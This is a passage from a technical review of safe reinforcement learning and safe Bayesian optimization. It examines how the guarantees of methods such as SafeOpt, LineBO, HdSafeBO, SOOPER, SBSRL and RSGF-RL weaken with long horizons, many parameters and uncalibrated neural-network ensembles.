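Feedback does not help when the controller lacks the power to correct an error. For example, the pendulum falls beyond a certain angle whatever the motor does. No finite L exists for the walking robot whose toe may catch on a step.

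The problem also remains when the learner measures the state at every step. Each measurement reduces the current error to almost zero, but the learner must be sure of its return path before it leaves the safe set, so it still has to predict that path.

### When noise makes the growth milder

Gaussian disturbances can also improve the bound. Suppose every step adds one with standard deviation σ to the position. A model error of e shifts the distribution of the next position by e. If e is much smaller than σ, the true and predicted distributions overlap almost completely, and one can pair their random outcomes so that the two positions are identical except with probability about 0.4·e/σ. As long as they are identical, no error carries over to the next step, so the probability that the two paths differ at some step within T steps is at most about 0.4·T·e/σ.

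With e = 0.1 millimetres, σ = 10 centimetres and T = 100, this is 4 per cent. For the same e and T, the Lipschitz bound with L = 1.1 allows an error of almost 14 metres. If the cost of each step is at most C, the expected total costs differ by at most 4 per cent of T · C, and in general this bound grows with T². *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a result of this kind, and its safety margin also grows with T². It notes that under weaker assumptions about the noise, the growth would be exponential again.

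For unknown dynamics, *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (2020) proves a regret bound that grows with the cube of the horizon. Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps multiplies that factor by 8, while the Lipschitz sum with L = 1.1 grows by a factor of nearly 14,000. The result has no safety constraints, and Prajapat and colleagues point out that it also assumes a limit on how badly even the worst policy can behave. For linear systems with quadratic costs, this assumption requires a stabilizing policy. That corresponds to L < 1 in their own analysis, where the growth is then also polynomial.

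The Gaussian argument bounds probabilities and average costs but not distances. Under a hard safety requirement, the 4 per cent would be added to the chance of an unsafe run, which is too much if δ is 1 per cent. The bound also weakens as the machine becomes more precise. With σ = 1 millimetre instead of 10 centimetres, the same model error gives a bound above 1, which places no limit on a probability. Gaussian disturbances have no upper limit, so no plan can guarantee that the machine stays inside a bounded region.

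### What a reset assumes

Much of the theory divides learning into episodes of fixed length that begin in the same state, or in one drawn from the same distribution. SafeOpt's trials are episodes in this sense, and SBSRL and SOOPER also rely on episodes.

A reset makes any environment ergodic, because the next episode begins at the start whatever the agent has done. It also stops prediction errors from growing past the end of an episode, so T is the length of one episode rather than the machine's working life. The theorems assume that the reset happens, but in practice someone has to carry a drone back to the start, for example, or another controller has to fly it there, and the safety guarantee covers neither. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its episodes require manual resets, which are difficult to carry out.

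A pendulum on a workbench is easy to reset, but a rover in a crater is not, and a drone can be reset only if it has not crashed. Resets are therefore unavailable after the failures that a safety rule is meant to prevent. A patient also cannot return to their state before the first dose, and a power grid cannot stop between trials.

SageDynX needs no resets and learns during a single continuous run. In simulations of a racing car and a drone, it accumulated about a tenth as much loss as a version that explored first and optimized afterwards. Instead of resets, the theory assumes that a known controller can keep the system inside a safe set under every plausible model. It also assumes that the learner can steer from any state in this set to any other in a limited time.

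A battery violates this assumption. Its charge is part of the drone's state and only falls during a flight, so no policy can return the drone to an earlier charge. Leaving the charge out of the model violates another assumption, that the system does not change.

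## How the guarantees weaken as problems grow

Long plans weaken a guarantee because prediction errors build up from step to step. A safe learner also makes much less progress when it has many parameters to tune. The quadrotor had two gains, but a humanoid robot can have hundreds of parameters. The safety proof doesn't depend on that number, so if its premises hold, SafeOpt is as safe with 100 parameters as with two.

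The theorem may still apply but allow almost no exploration. The user may then pick less cautious constants until the learner starts to explore, at which point the theorem no longer applies.

Both already happen with a single input. When Fiedler and colleagues compared SafeOpt with LoSBO on 100 random functions of norm 10, they also ran SafeOpt with other scaling factors:

| How the team set β | Exploration never started | Safety violation | Final performance |
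|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with a norm bound of 20 | 68.3% of runs | 0% of runs | 77% |
| Formula with the true norm, 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 82% |
| Formula with an assumed norm of 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 89% |
| Constant β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 89% |

An engineer choosing among these settings by performance would pick one of the last two, which have no valid guarantee. Tokmak and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated control tasks with one or two parameters. With a small norm bound, SafeOpt often violated safety, for example by crashing a lunar lander. With a large bound, it mostly explored very cautiously or stopped early.

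### Covering the space with trials

Rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1. With L = 2, a trial that clears the threshold by 0.2 certifies every setting within a distance of 0.1. These settings form a disc if there are two parameters and a ball if there are more. LoSBO's safe set is a union of such balls, apart from the seed set. To certify the whole cube of settings, the volumes of the balls must add up to at least 1. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume

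V = π^(d/2) · r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Parameters | Volume of a ball of radius 0.1 | Trials needed, at least | Points in a grid with 100 per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 32 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 0.0000052 | 190,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.00000000026 | 3.9 billion | 10²⁰ |

At five seconds per flight, without a break, 190,000 flights take 11 days and 3.9 billion take about 620 years. The true numbers of flights are higher because the balls overlap and stick out of the cube.

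Assuming a fixed radius is also optimistic, because L tends to rise with the number of parameters. If safety can fall at a rate of 1 along each of d axes, it can fall at a rate of √d along the diagonal. Going from two parameters to ten then shrinks the radius from 0.1 to 0.045, which raises the last count to 12 trillion.

SafeOpt can do somewhat better than one ball per trial because it combines measurements. But with a length scale of 0.1, a trial gives little information about settings more than 0.2 away.

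A learner can cross the cube without covering it. With ten parameters, the centre is 1.58 from a corner, so a learner that has the right direction can go from one to the other in 16 steps of 0.1. It needs the billions of trials only to rule out a better setting elsewhere.

### When the grid is too coarse

SafeOpt also has to compute its confidence band at every grid point in every round. At a billion points per second, a round takes 17 minutes with 10¹² points and about 3,200 years with 10²⁰. Users therefore make the grid coarser, which can stop exploration.

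Tokmak and colleagues had this problem with two simulated running robots, the half cheetah with six parameters and the ant with eight. They first trained a neural network to control each robot. They then made part of its body thicker, to imitate the move from a simulator to a real machine, and let SafeOpt tune a constant correction to each motor command. A fall counted as unsafe. The grids had 8 points per axis for the half cheetah and 5 for the ant, for totals of 262,144 and 390,625. SafeOpt barely explored even with a small norm bound, which they attribute to the coarse grid.

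A short calculation supports this. In their version of SafeOpt, a setting can certify its neighbour only if it clears the threshold by at least

B · √(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two settings and κ = 1. The kernel's length scale was 0.1 and neighbouring points were 0.14 apart for the half cheetah and 0.25 for the ant, so ρ was 0.29 and 0.07. The required margins are 1.19·B and 1.36·B. But a function with norm at most B never exceeds B, and the safety threshold was 0. So no valid norm bound, large or small, would have let SafeOpt certify a single new setting. That would take at least 12 points per axis, which makes 3 million points for the half cheetah and 430 million for the ant.

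The team's own algorithm gives each local box a separate grid. In the smallest boxes the points are 20 times closer together, and the required margins fall to 0.12·B and 0.20·B. The algorithm improved both robots without an unsafe trial. Its safety theorem still applies in high dimensions, given the assumption about randomly generated functions, but the team leaves a proof of optimality to future work.

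### How much there is to learn

Exploration theorems measure the difficulty of a learning problem by the maximum information gain. For N measurements,

γ_N = max ½ ln det(I + K/λ)

where the maximum is over all choices of N inputs. The two example flights had a determinant of about 7,865, so they provided ½ ln 7,865 = 4.5 units of information. Two flights at completely unrelated settings would have provided 4.6.

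If the learner always measures where it is most uncertain, its remaining uncertainty shrinks roughly like √(γ_N / N). It therefore learns the function only if γ_N grows more slowly than N. The usual growth rates for d inputs are

- squared exponential kernel: at most about (ln N)^(d+1)
- Matérn kernel with smoothness ν: about N^(d/(2ν+d)), ignoring logarithms

With the quadrotor's kernel (ν = 3/2), the exponent of N is 0.4 for two inputs, 0.67 for six and 0.77 for ten.

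The Matérn rate follows from the energy formula for the norm. In d dimensions, S(ω) falls like ω^−(2ν+d) as the frequency ω rises. N noisy measurements can detect an oscillation only if N · S(ω) exceeds the noise variance, which holds up to a frequency of about N^(1/(2ν+d)). The number of different oscillations below a given frequency grows like the d-th power of that frequency, so the number that can be detected grows like N^(d/(2ν+d)).

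The squared exponential rate also worsens as inputs are added, although it looks much better because it contains only a logarithm. Ignoring constants, the bound shows that the learner learns something only once (ln N)^(d+1) is smaller than N, which takes about 94 measurements for two inputs, 2 billion for six, and 5 × 10¹⁷ for ten.

### Smoothness against dimension

Some theorems require γ to grow much more slowly than N. SafeOpt's bound on exploration time contains β²γ, and β² grows with γ, so γ² must grow more slowly than N. Fiedler and colleagues point out that SafeOpt's exploration guarantee is empty for kernels where γ grows too fast.

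*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires γ³ to grow more slowly than N for SBSRL to finish in finite time with a nearly optimal policy. With a Matérn kernel, this means

3d / (2ν + d) < 1, or ν > d

Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's total regret after N episodes grows at most like γ^(7/2) · √N. This bound guarantees that the average regret goes to zero only if γ⁷ grows more slowly than N. By the same calculation as before, that requires 7d < 2ν + d, or ν > 3d.

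| Inputs | SafeOpt needs ν above | SBSRL needs ν above | SOOPER needs ν above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

These requirements use the sharpest growth rate for γ. Older bounds on γ have d(d + 1) in place of d, which would raise every requirement.

The quadrotor's kernel, with ν = 1.5, meets only the SafeOpt requirement for two inputs. For SBSRL and SOOPER, the inputs are the state and the action together. Even a pendulum has three inputs (angle, speed and motor command), so ν would have to be above 3 for SBSRL and above 9 for SOOPER.

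A function in the Matérn class has roughly ν + d/2 derivatives. With ten inputs, the dynamics would need more than 15 derivatives for SBSRL's theorem and more than 35 for SOOPER's. Ordinary physical forces can be less smooth than this. Air drag, for example, is proportional to velocity times its absolute value, so its second derivative jumps where the motion changes direction. With a Matérn kernel, SBSRL's theorem about finishing in finite time would not apply to a system with such drag unless the prior model already described the drag exactly.

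The SBSRL paper's condition isn't mild for a Matérn kernel with many inputs, although the paper calls it mild and says that Matérn kernels with sufficiently large smoothness satisfy it. The squared exponential kernel satisfies it in any dimension, but its class contains only infinitely differentiable functions, and the bound becomes useful only after an enormous number of measurements.

The safety theorems of SBSRL and SOOPER still hold, because they do not limit the growth of γ. But SOOPER explores less, because it adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted cost, and a larger penalty makes it switch to its cautious prior policy earlier. The penalty is proportional to (1 + √n)·β, where n is the number of state variables. Going from 4 state variables to 45 raises the first factor from 3 to 7.7, and β grows with γ.

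### Searching one line at a time

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) avoids the large grid by searching along lines. Its algorithm, LineBO, draws a line through the best setting found so far, searches along it, and then draws the next line through the new best setting. Each line needs only about 100 grid points, whatever the number of parameters. The safe version uses SafeOpt to search each line.

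The safety guarantee holds in full on every line. A function cannot be steeper or have a larger norm on a line than on the whole space, so bounds on its steepness and norm valid for the whole space are also valid on the line.

The results on optimality are weaker. For random lines and no safety constraint, the team proved that after K lines the remaining error is at most about

(1/K)^(2/(dₑ − 1)) + ε

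where ε is the accuracy of each line search and dₑ is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function varies at all. To make the first term ten times smaller, LineBO needs 10 times as many lines if dₑ is 3, but about 32,000 times as many if dₑ is 10.

The search is much faster close to an optimum. If the function is bowl-shaped there, each random line reduces the expected error by a fraction of about 1/(c·d), where c is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. With c = 10, halving the error takes about 70 lines for 10 parameters and 280 for 40. The number of lines grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, but the errors of the individual line searches add up to as much as c·d·ε.

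With safety constraints, LineBO can miss settings that SafeOpt would reach. Kirschner and colleagues mention a U-shaped safe region. If the search starts at the top of one arm and the best setting is at the top of the other, a straight line between them crosses unsafe ground. The safe route around the U may pass through settings worse than the current one, but LineBO only searches along lines through the best setting found so far.

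Researchers used the method to tune SwissFEL, a Swiss X-ray laser driven by an electron accelerator. Experts chose between 5 and 40 parameters to tune, such as the currents in the focusing magnets. In one comparison, the method reached a higher pulse energy than the previous expert setting after 600 steps, or about 15 minutes. The version with SafeOpt satisfied its safety constraint.

This is good evidence that line search can improve a machine with many parameters, but weaker evidence about safety. The monitors for lost electrons were unavailable during the tests, so the constraint was mainly a minimum pulse energy, which matters to the laser's users. The test with 40 parameters was run only once. The team chose lines along estimated directions of improvement, while its convergence theorems are about random directions.

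### Searching inside certified balls

Fiedler and colleagues removed the grid from LoSBO. Because the safe set is a union of balls, their algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, runs an ordinary optimizer from several starting points in each ball, then tries the setting with the highest upper limit. There are only about as many balls as trials, so the computation remains manageable with ten parameters.

The algorithm has the same safety proof as LoSBO and, like LoSBO, no exploration guarantee. It also drops SafeOpt's list of expanders, and Sui and colleagues had found that a rule of this kind can get stuck. On functions of one input, the algorithm did only slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with a valid band.

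The tests in higher dimensions used standard functions of two and six inputs and a single smooth hill in ten dimensions, f(x) = exp(−4‖x‖²). The team compared the algorithm only with random search. Each ten-dimensional run started 0.48 from the peak, where the hill has 40 per cent of its full height, so the learner had to climb a nearby slope rather than explore a ten-dimensional space. As in the LoSBO tests, the team calculated L from the true functions.

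### Accepting some unsafe trials

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* presents HdSafeBO, an algorithm that accepts settings based on an optimistic estimate of their safety. It searches only in a box around the best safe setting found so far. The box grows after a series of improvements and shrinks after a series of failures, which include unsafe trials. All the experiments used β = 2, for which the paper's theorem guarantees only a 2.3 per cent chance that a trial is safe.

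In a test with 1,000 inputs, of which 40 mattered, SafeOpt could not expand its safe set. HdSafeBO found better settings than five other methods, and 81 per cent of its trials were safe, compared with 77 to 78 per cent for the others. The safety function was a random draw from a Gaussian process, with a threshold of −0.75. If its standard deviation was 1, about 77 per cent of all settings were safe, so the other methods were no safer than random choice and HdSafeBO was only a little safer.

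The largest task was a simulated hand with 55 muscles that had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The controller had 3,575 parameters, and none of the other methods made progress with so many. Reducing the 55 muscles to 5 typical patterns of combined activity left 325 parameters. The patterns came from an agent that had already trained for 150,000 steps in the simulator, where dropping a bottle does no harm. The safety limit was lenient, since a trial counted as unsafe only if the bottle landed faster than it did on average under random control.

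An experiment with a paralysed patient is closer to the intended use. The patient had an electrode array on the spinal cord, and the team aimed to activate one leg muscle without the others. After 132 trials with settings from clinical practice, the team ran 504 more over a month, 441 of them with settings that HdSafeBO recommended. Control improved for 7 of 8 muscles. Three of the recommended settings were unsafe and caused large leg movements, but no pain or injury.

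Three unsafe trials in 441 is a low rate, but it would violate a requirement that every trial be safe. The theorem doesn't explain the low rate, because it allows up to 97.7 per cent of trials to be unsafe. The team had restricted the search to settings consistent with clinical experience, and it warns that the algorithm may be less safe on a completely unexplored problem. HdSafeBO doesn't guarantee that every trial will be safe or that the result will be optimal.

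### Few effective dimensions

The covering argument assumes that every parameter matters. Kirschner and colleagues note that many large problems have a much lower effective dimension. On SwissFEL, for example, some parameters duplicate the effects of others.

If only two of ten parameters affect safety and the learner knows which two, each trial certifies all values of the other eight, and the minimum number of trials falls from 3.9 billion to 32. But a learner that doesn't know which parameters matter can certify only the ball around each point it tries.

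Safe trials cannot establish which parameters matter for safety, for the same reason that they cannot give an upper limit on L. Suppose one parameter caps how far a drone may tilt. The drone never reaches the cap in gentle flights, so the parameter appears to have no effect, but in an aggressive flight it can determine whether the drone crashes. A parameter can also affect safety without affecting performance.

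LineBO converges faster when the effective dimension dₑ is lower, and it does not need dₑ as an input. But its global error bound still shrinks very slowly when dₑ is 10, and dₑ may be much higher. It was 40 in HdSafeBO's synthetic test, where covering the effective dimensions alone with balls of radius 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁸ trials.

Another option is to choose a few directions in advance and search only along those. As with a line, the slope limit still holds, so safety is unaffected, but the best setting may lie outside the chosen directions. Curved reductions are riskier. For the spinal electrodes, HdSafeBO used a neural network to compress the settings, and its safety result requires the compression to preserve distances. The correlation between original and compressed distances was 0.97, so distances were well preserved on average. But a safety proof depends on the worst pair of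 settings, and two settings that were originally far apart might be close together after compression.

### Local improvement

Users of large systems often start from a setting that works and want to improve it rather than find the best one. The experiments achieved this more modest goal for the laser, the half cheetah and the ant, with far fewer trials than the covering argument requires.

The algorithm still needs more trials as the number of parameters grows. With d parameters, the squared slope along a random line averages 1/d of the squared steepest slope, so with 40 parameters a random line is typically about 16 per cent as steep as the best direction. On SwissFEL, the algorithm took about one small step per parameter to find a good direction. Those steps take little time on a laser that fires 25 times a second, but 40 extra trials are a serious burden if each one involves a patient.

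Local search is easiest to keep safe when one function measures both performance and safety. Every improvement then increases the margin above the threshold, so the learner can take larger steps. When the two are separate, the best setting often lies at the safety limit. A motor, for example, delivers the most power just below the temperature at which it fails. At the safety limit, the learner has the least data and depends most on its slope limit or norm bound.

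## Safe exploration with neural networks: proofs and experiments

Gaussian process regression also becomes slow in large problems. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long. A robot that records its state 60 times a second collects thousands of measurements within minutes. Recent work on safe reinforcement learning therefore often uses neural networks in its experiments.

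Many of these papers prove a safety theorem for a Gaussian process model, assuming that the user knows the norm bound, the noise level and sometimes several Lipschitz constants. They then run experiments with an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process and a safety penalty or margin chosen by hand. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) starts from a neural model instead, but it too tests only a practical simplification of the method it derives.

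### Why disagreement is not calibration

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same design, each starting from different random weights and seeing the training data in a different order. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the hope that the networks agree where there is data and disagree elsewhere.

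The safety theorems also require a calibrated model: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true system must lie within β standard deviations of the prediction at every state and action. Suppose that all members of an ensemble share an error of 0.3, and that their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The ensemble then gives an uncertainty of 0.05, although the truth lies six standard deviations from its prediction. Adding members does not help, because the shared error does not make them disagree. Networks with the same design and data can easily share errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that strongly correlated members give a narrow uncertainty even when their shared prediction is wrong.

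The disagreement can also depend on the training setup. Suppose each member of the ensemble is a linear model of a drone, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is an extra payload that was zero in every training flight. Gradient descent adjusts w₁ but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the predictions for those flights, so each member keeps its random starting value of w₂. If these values are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the members disagree by about 0.1 at a payload of 1, whatever the payload's real effect is. If the true w₂ is 2, the true effect is about 20 standard deviations from the ensemble's mean. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, for linear models, the ensemble's variance can be smaller or larger than the correct Bayesian variance by any factor, depending on the scale of the starting weights.

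The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard because they beat approximate Bayesian methods on calibration in several independent benchmarks. But a method with the best average calibration can still be badly wrong in the few states where a robot is about to crash.

One remedy is to multiply the disagreement by a constant. *JUCAL* (2026) does this for classification, and illustrates it with an ensemble whose disagreement grows too little away from the data. As with the slope limit L, a safe learner cannot use data from the states it has visited to confirm that the constant is large enough elsewhere.

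### SOOPER: a learner with a cautious fallback

SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, combines a cautious prior policy with a learner that tries to outperform it. The safety limit d applies to the expected total cost of an episode, in which each later step counts less by a factor γ. Before every action, SOOPER estimates what the rest of the episode would cost if the learner took this action and the prior policy did everything afterwards:

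Q(s, a) = expected sum of γᵏ · (cost + λ · uncertainty) over the remaining steps k = 0, 1, 2, …

The calculation uses the model's average prediction. The penalty λ · uncertainty covers the model's errors, so that SOOPER does not have to search for the worst plausible model, which would be intractable. At step t, the learner may act only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

Otherwise the prior policy acts. For example, with d = 10 and no discounting, if the cost so far is 4 and Q is 5, the total is 9 and the learner acts. If the cost so far later reaches 6 and Q is 4.5, the total is 10.5 and the prior policy takes over. The earlier checks have set aside enough of the budget for it.

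Theorem 1 in the paper concludes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the expected-cost limit. It assumes a calibrated model, Gaussian noise, a known norm bound, known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, a safe prior policy, and a penalty weight of

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ

where n is the number of state variables, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's maximum.

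This weight is very large for ordinary values. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 5 and σ = 0.1, λ is 99 × 3 × 50 = 14,850. The discount factors over an episode sum to 100, so an uncertainty of 0.00001 at every step adds about 15 to the estimated cost. With a limit of 10, the prior policy would stay in control until the uncertainty fell below 0.000007. With this noise, reaching that level at a single state takes more than 200 million measurements.

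The theorem's assumption about the prior policy also seems too weak, because the policy has to meet the cost limit only on average over starting positions. Suppose the limit is 10, and the prior policy has a cost of 5 from half of the starting positions and 14 from the other half, for an average of 9.5. The switching rule lets the learner raise the cost from the first half to almost 10, while the cost from the second half stays at 14, so the average rises to almost 12. To exclude this, the prior policy would have to stay within the limit from practically every position. Random events during an episode can cause the same problem.

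In the experiments, an ensemble supplies the uncertainty, and λ is a tunable setting. The algorithm also learns the reward and the cost, which the main theorem treats as known. The agent trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the prior policy. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid the switch whenever it can safely do better. Without these early endings, the agent continued to incur high costs on two tasks.

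Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, with five random seeds each. They trained the prior policies in a simulator that differed from the test environment. The race car's training simulator, for example, left out the interaction between tyres and ground. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks, while some competing methods exceeded it. It also remained safe when the team added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, a kind of noise the theorem does not cover.

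SOOPER then learned on a real remote-controlled race car, which it steered 60 times a second towards a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five seeds, the final policy earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. A second experiment, which started from a policy trained on about ten minutes of driving data, gave similar results.

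### SBSRL: one policy, many sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles model errors without a penalty. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws M random models of the system and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below the limit by a margin in every model. If one of the M models is within a small distance ζ of the true system everywhere, the policy's expected cost on the true system is almost the same as in that model, and the margin covers the difference. As data arrive, SBSRL clips every model to the current confidence band, so the models come closer together and more policies pass.

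Given a norm bound, Gaussian noise and a prior model good enough to certify a first policy, the policies of all episodes meet the expected-cost limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The theorem does not assume that the true system is itself a random draw, as the methods by Tokmak and colleagues do. It relies on a result from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), which requires

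M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n · (B²/2 + φ)))

Here n is again the number of state variables, and φ is the small-ball term: a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of its mean everywhere with probability exp(−φ). With δ = 0.01, and leaving out φ altogether, the formula gives:

| State variables | Models needed if B = 1 | Models needed if B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| 7 | 151 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
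| 12 | 1,856 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

The small-ball term makes these numbers far larger. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prior policy beats the limit by 1. With four state variables, ζ must be below 0.000005. A random function with a standard deviation of 1 has a probability of about 0.000004 of being that close to its mean at any one input. For B = 3, even one input raises M from 3 × 10⁸ to more than 10³⁰.

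The Gaussian process experiments used 30 models, and the neural network experiments used an ensemble of 5. For four state variables and B = 3, the formula guarantees only about a one-in-two-million chance that one of 30 models is close to the truth, even without φ.

However, the bound on M is sufficient for safety, not necessary. It is enough that at least one sampled model is as dangerous for the policy as the real system, even if no model is accurate everywhere. If the real system were another draw from the same source as the models, a policy chosen in advance would be more dangerous in it than in all M models with probability 1/(M + 1), which is 17 per cent for 5 models and 3 per cent for 30. This rough calculation makes it plausible that a few models often suffice. But it assumes that the real system comes from the same source as the models, which the theorem does not require. It is also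 too optimistic, because SBSRL searches for policies that do well in these same models.

The paper describes its bound as a conservative worst case, and its experiments fit this. With Gaussian processes, SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart without exceeding the limit in any of five seeds. A version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. The main runs drew a fresh random error at every step, which is faster than keeping M fixed models but isn't covered by the theory. In a separate comparison, the version that the theory covers also had no violations, while a variant that redrew its models from updated data had small violations on the cart.

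The neural version ran on the same kind of race car as SOOPER. Its input combined several past measurements and commands into 45 numbers to allow for delays. The team first trained the ensemble on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. SBSRL improved on the prior policy and kept the average cost within the budget, while a version that used only the ensemble's average had higher costs. The cost measured the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres, so a run could count as safe even if the car touched an obstacle.

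In further simulations, SBSRL again stayed within its limits, while MBPO, a standard method without safety margins, exceeded them in some tasks. The paper presents the neural version as a heuristic to which the Gaussian process theorems do not apply.

### A humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, presents RSGF-RL, an algorithm that doesn't need a model of the system. It builds on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method that improves a policy network in small steps. RSGF-RL checks each proposed change to the network's weights against a safety condition. If the change fails, the algorithm replaces it with the most similar change that passes. The check uses estimates from N trial runs of the current policy.

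For a safe starting policy, the paper proves that the constraint violation stays below a small limit over K updates, with probability at least 1 − K·δ′. The limit depends on the bias of the estimates and on a sampling error ε. Among other things, the proof requires

N ≥ 2p · G² · ln(4p/δ′) / ε²

where p is the number of weights and G limits the size of each coordinate in the gradient estimates.

For its squatting task, the team used a network with more than 160,000 weights and updated it about 6,000 times. With G = 1, ε = 0.1 and a total failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula requires almost 900 million runs for each update. The team used 4,096 parallel simulations, each contributing about half a second of movement per update.

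The paper acknowledges that its experiments do not meet the conditions on the number of runs and the step size, that the team has no tight bounds on the bias, and that the analysis does not directly cover the crawling task, whose height limit changed during training. It also notes that the policies were much safer in practice than the guarantee implies.

The tasks included walking, squatting and crawling for a Unitree G1 humanoid and obstacle avoidance for a small drone. Over five seeds, RSGF-RL broke the safety rules in far fewer episodes than plain PPO. On the squatting task, it was also safer than the standard constrained methods CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well there, but only with a suitable penalty weight, and the right weight depends strongly on the task.

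All of this learning took place in simulators, where a fall does no damage. The team transferred the policies to the real robots without further training, so the hardware results are evidence about safe operation after learning. SOOPER and SBSRL, by contrast, learned on the car itself.

### Applying the theorem to two settings of a trained network

A team can also train the network on recorded data and use a Gaussian process only to choose a few of the trained network's settings. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a policy that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs. In principle, a user who can tolerate a cost of 20 sets the target cost to 20. In tests, the actual cost was above the target in some tasks and far below it in others. In one task, it was above some targets and far below others.

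Their method, PLS, therefore treats the actual reward and cost as unknown functions of the two targets and optimizes the targets with safe trials, much as the quadrotor team tuned two gains. With only two inputs, the covering problem is manageable however large the network is. However, the learner can only choose among behaviours that the trained network can already produce. The proof that a Gaussian process suits these functions also needs its own assumptions, such as nearly deterministic dynamics and enough recorded data near the chosen targets.

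### What a few runs without violations show

If a method has a violation in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing none in k independent runs is (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest violation rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

| Independent runs, all safe | Violation rates the result excludes |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 63% |
| 5 | above 45% |
| 25 | above 11% |
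| 299 | above 1% |

Five clean runs on the race car are thus compatible with a failure rate of 40%. A team would need about 300 clean runs to support a claim of δ = 0.01 by experiment alone.

Counting episodes instead of runs overstates the evidence, because all episodes of a run share one model and an error in it affects many of them. Three seeds with 75 episodes each make 225 episodes, which would exclude violation rates above 1.3 per cent per episode if the episodes were independent. The 25 simulated runs per task in the SBSRL paper are not fully independent either, because they combine five prior models with five seeds each. On the real car, both teams report the average cost over the seeds, which can be within the limit even when a single run exceeds it.

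A new seed changes the network's starting weights and the random events of the run, but not the car, the floor or the tyres. Repeated runs therefore test whether the method fails by chance on one system, and reveal little about other systems. For that one system, they can be more informative than they appear in the table. When a premise is false, a method often fails either almost always or almost never on a given function, as Fiedler and colleagues found for SafeOpt's confidence band. Five runs without a failure are good evidence that the method does not fail almost always on this system.

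Comparing methods takes far fewer runs. Suppose one method has a violation in all five of its runs and another has none in five. If both were equally safe, the chance that all five violations would fall in the first method's runs is only 1 in 252. The violations by the versions without safety margins are therefore among the most useful results in these papers. They show that the tasks were dangerous enough to test the methods, and that allowing for model uncertainty made a difference.

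Researchers who expect some failures can report how often they happen. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) aims to minimise falls rather than prevent them all. Its algorithm hands control to a recovery controller whenever a simulated robot leaves a region that the designer considers safe. Over ten seeds, three robots fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often with this algorithm than with PPO. On the four-legged Ant, 8.7 per cent of recovery attempts still ended in a fall. These figures are less reassuring than "no violations in five runs", but a user can weigh them against the damage a fall would do.

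### Theory as a guide to design

These theorems are arguably useful even when nobody can meet their constants, because they guide algorithm design. SOOPER's proof shows which quantity to compare with the budget and when to switch to the prior policy. SBSRL's proof shows why a policy should pass in every model, not just the average one. Wendl and colleagues built their neural version to follow the theoretical algorithm closely, and they regard the race car results as evidence that the theory carries over to real machines.

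Several experiments support this. Wendl and colleagues found that SOOPER met its limit more reliably at higher values of λ and earned higher rewards at lower ones, as the theory predicts. Larger ensembles gave SBSRL a wider safety margin and slightly lower rewards. RSGF-RL has no penalty weight, and its other settings needed little tuning on the drone.

These results confirm the direction of each effect, but whether a particular machine stays safe depends on the size of λ or M. The values from the theorems are too large to use, so the team has to find workable ones by experiment. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a new machine it has the same drawback as tuning β by trial and error.

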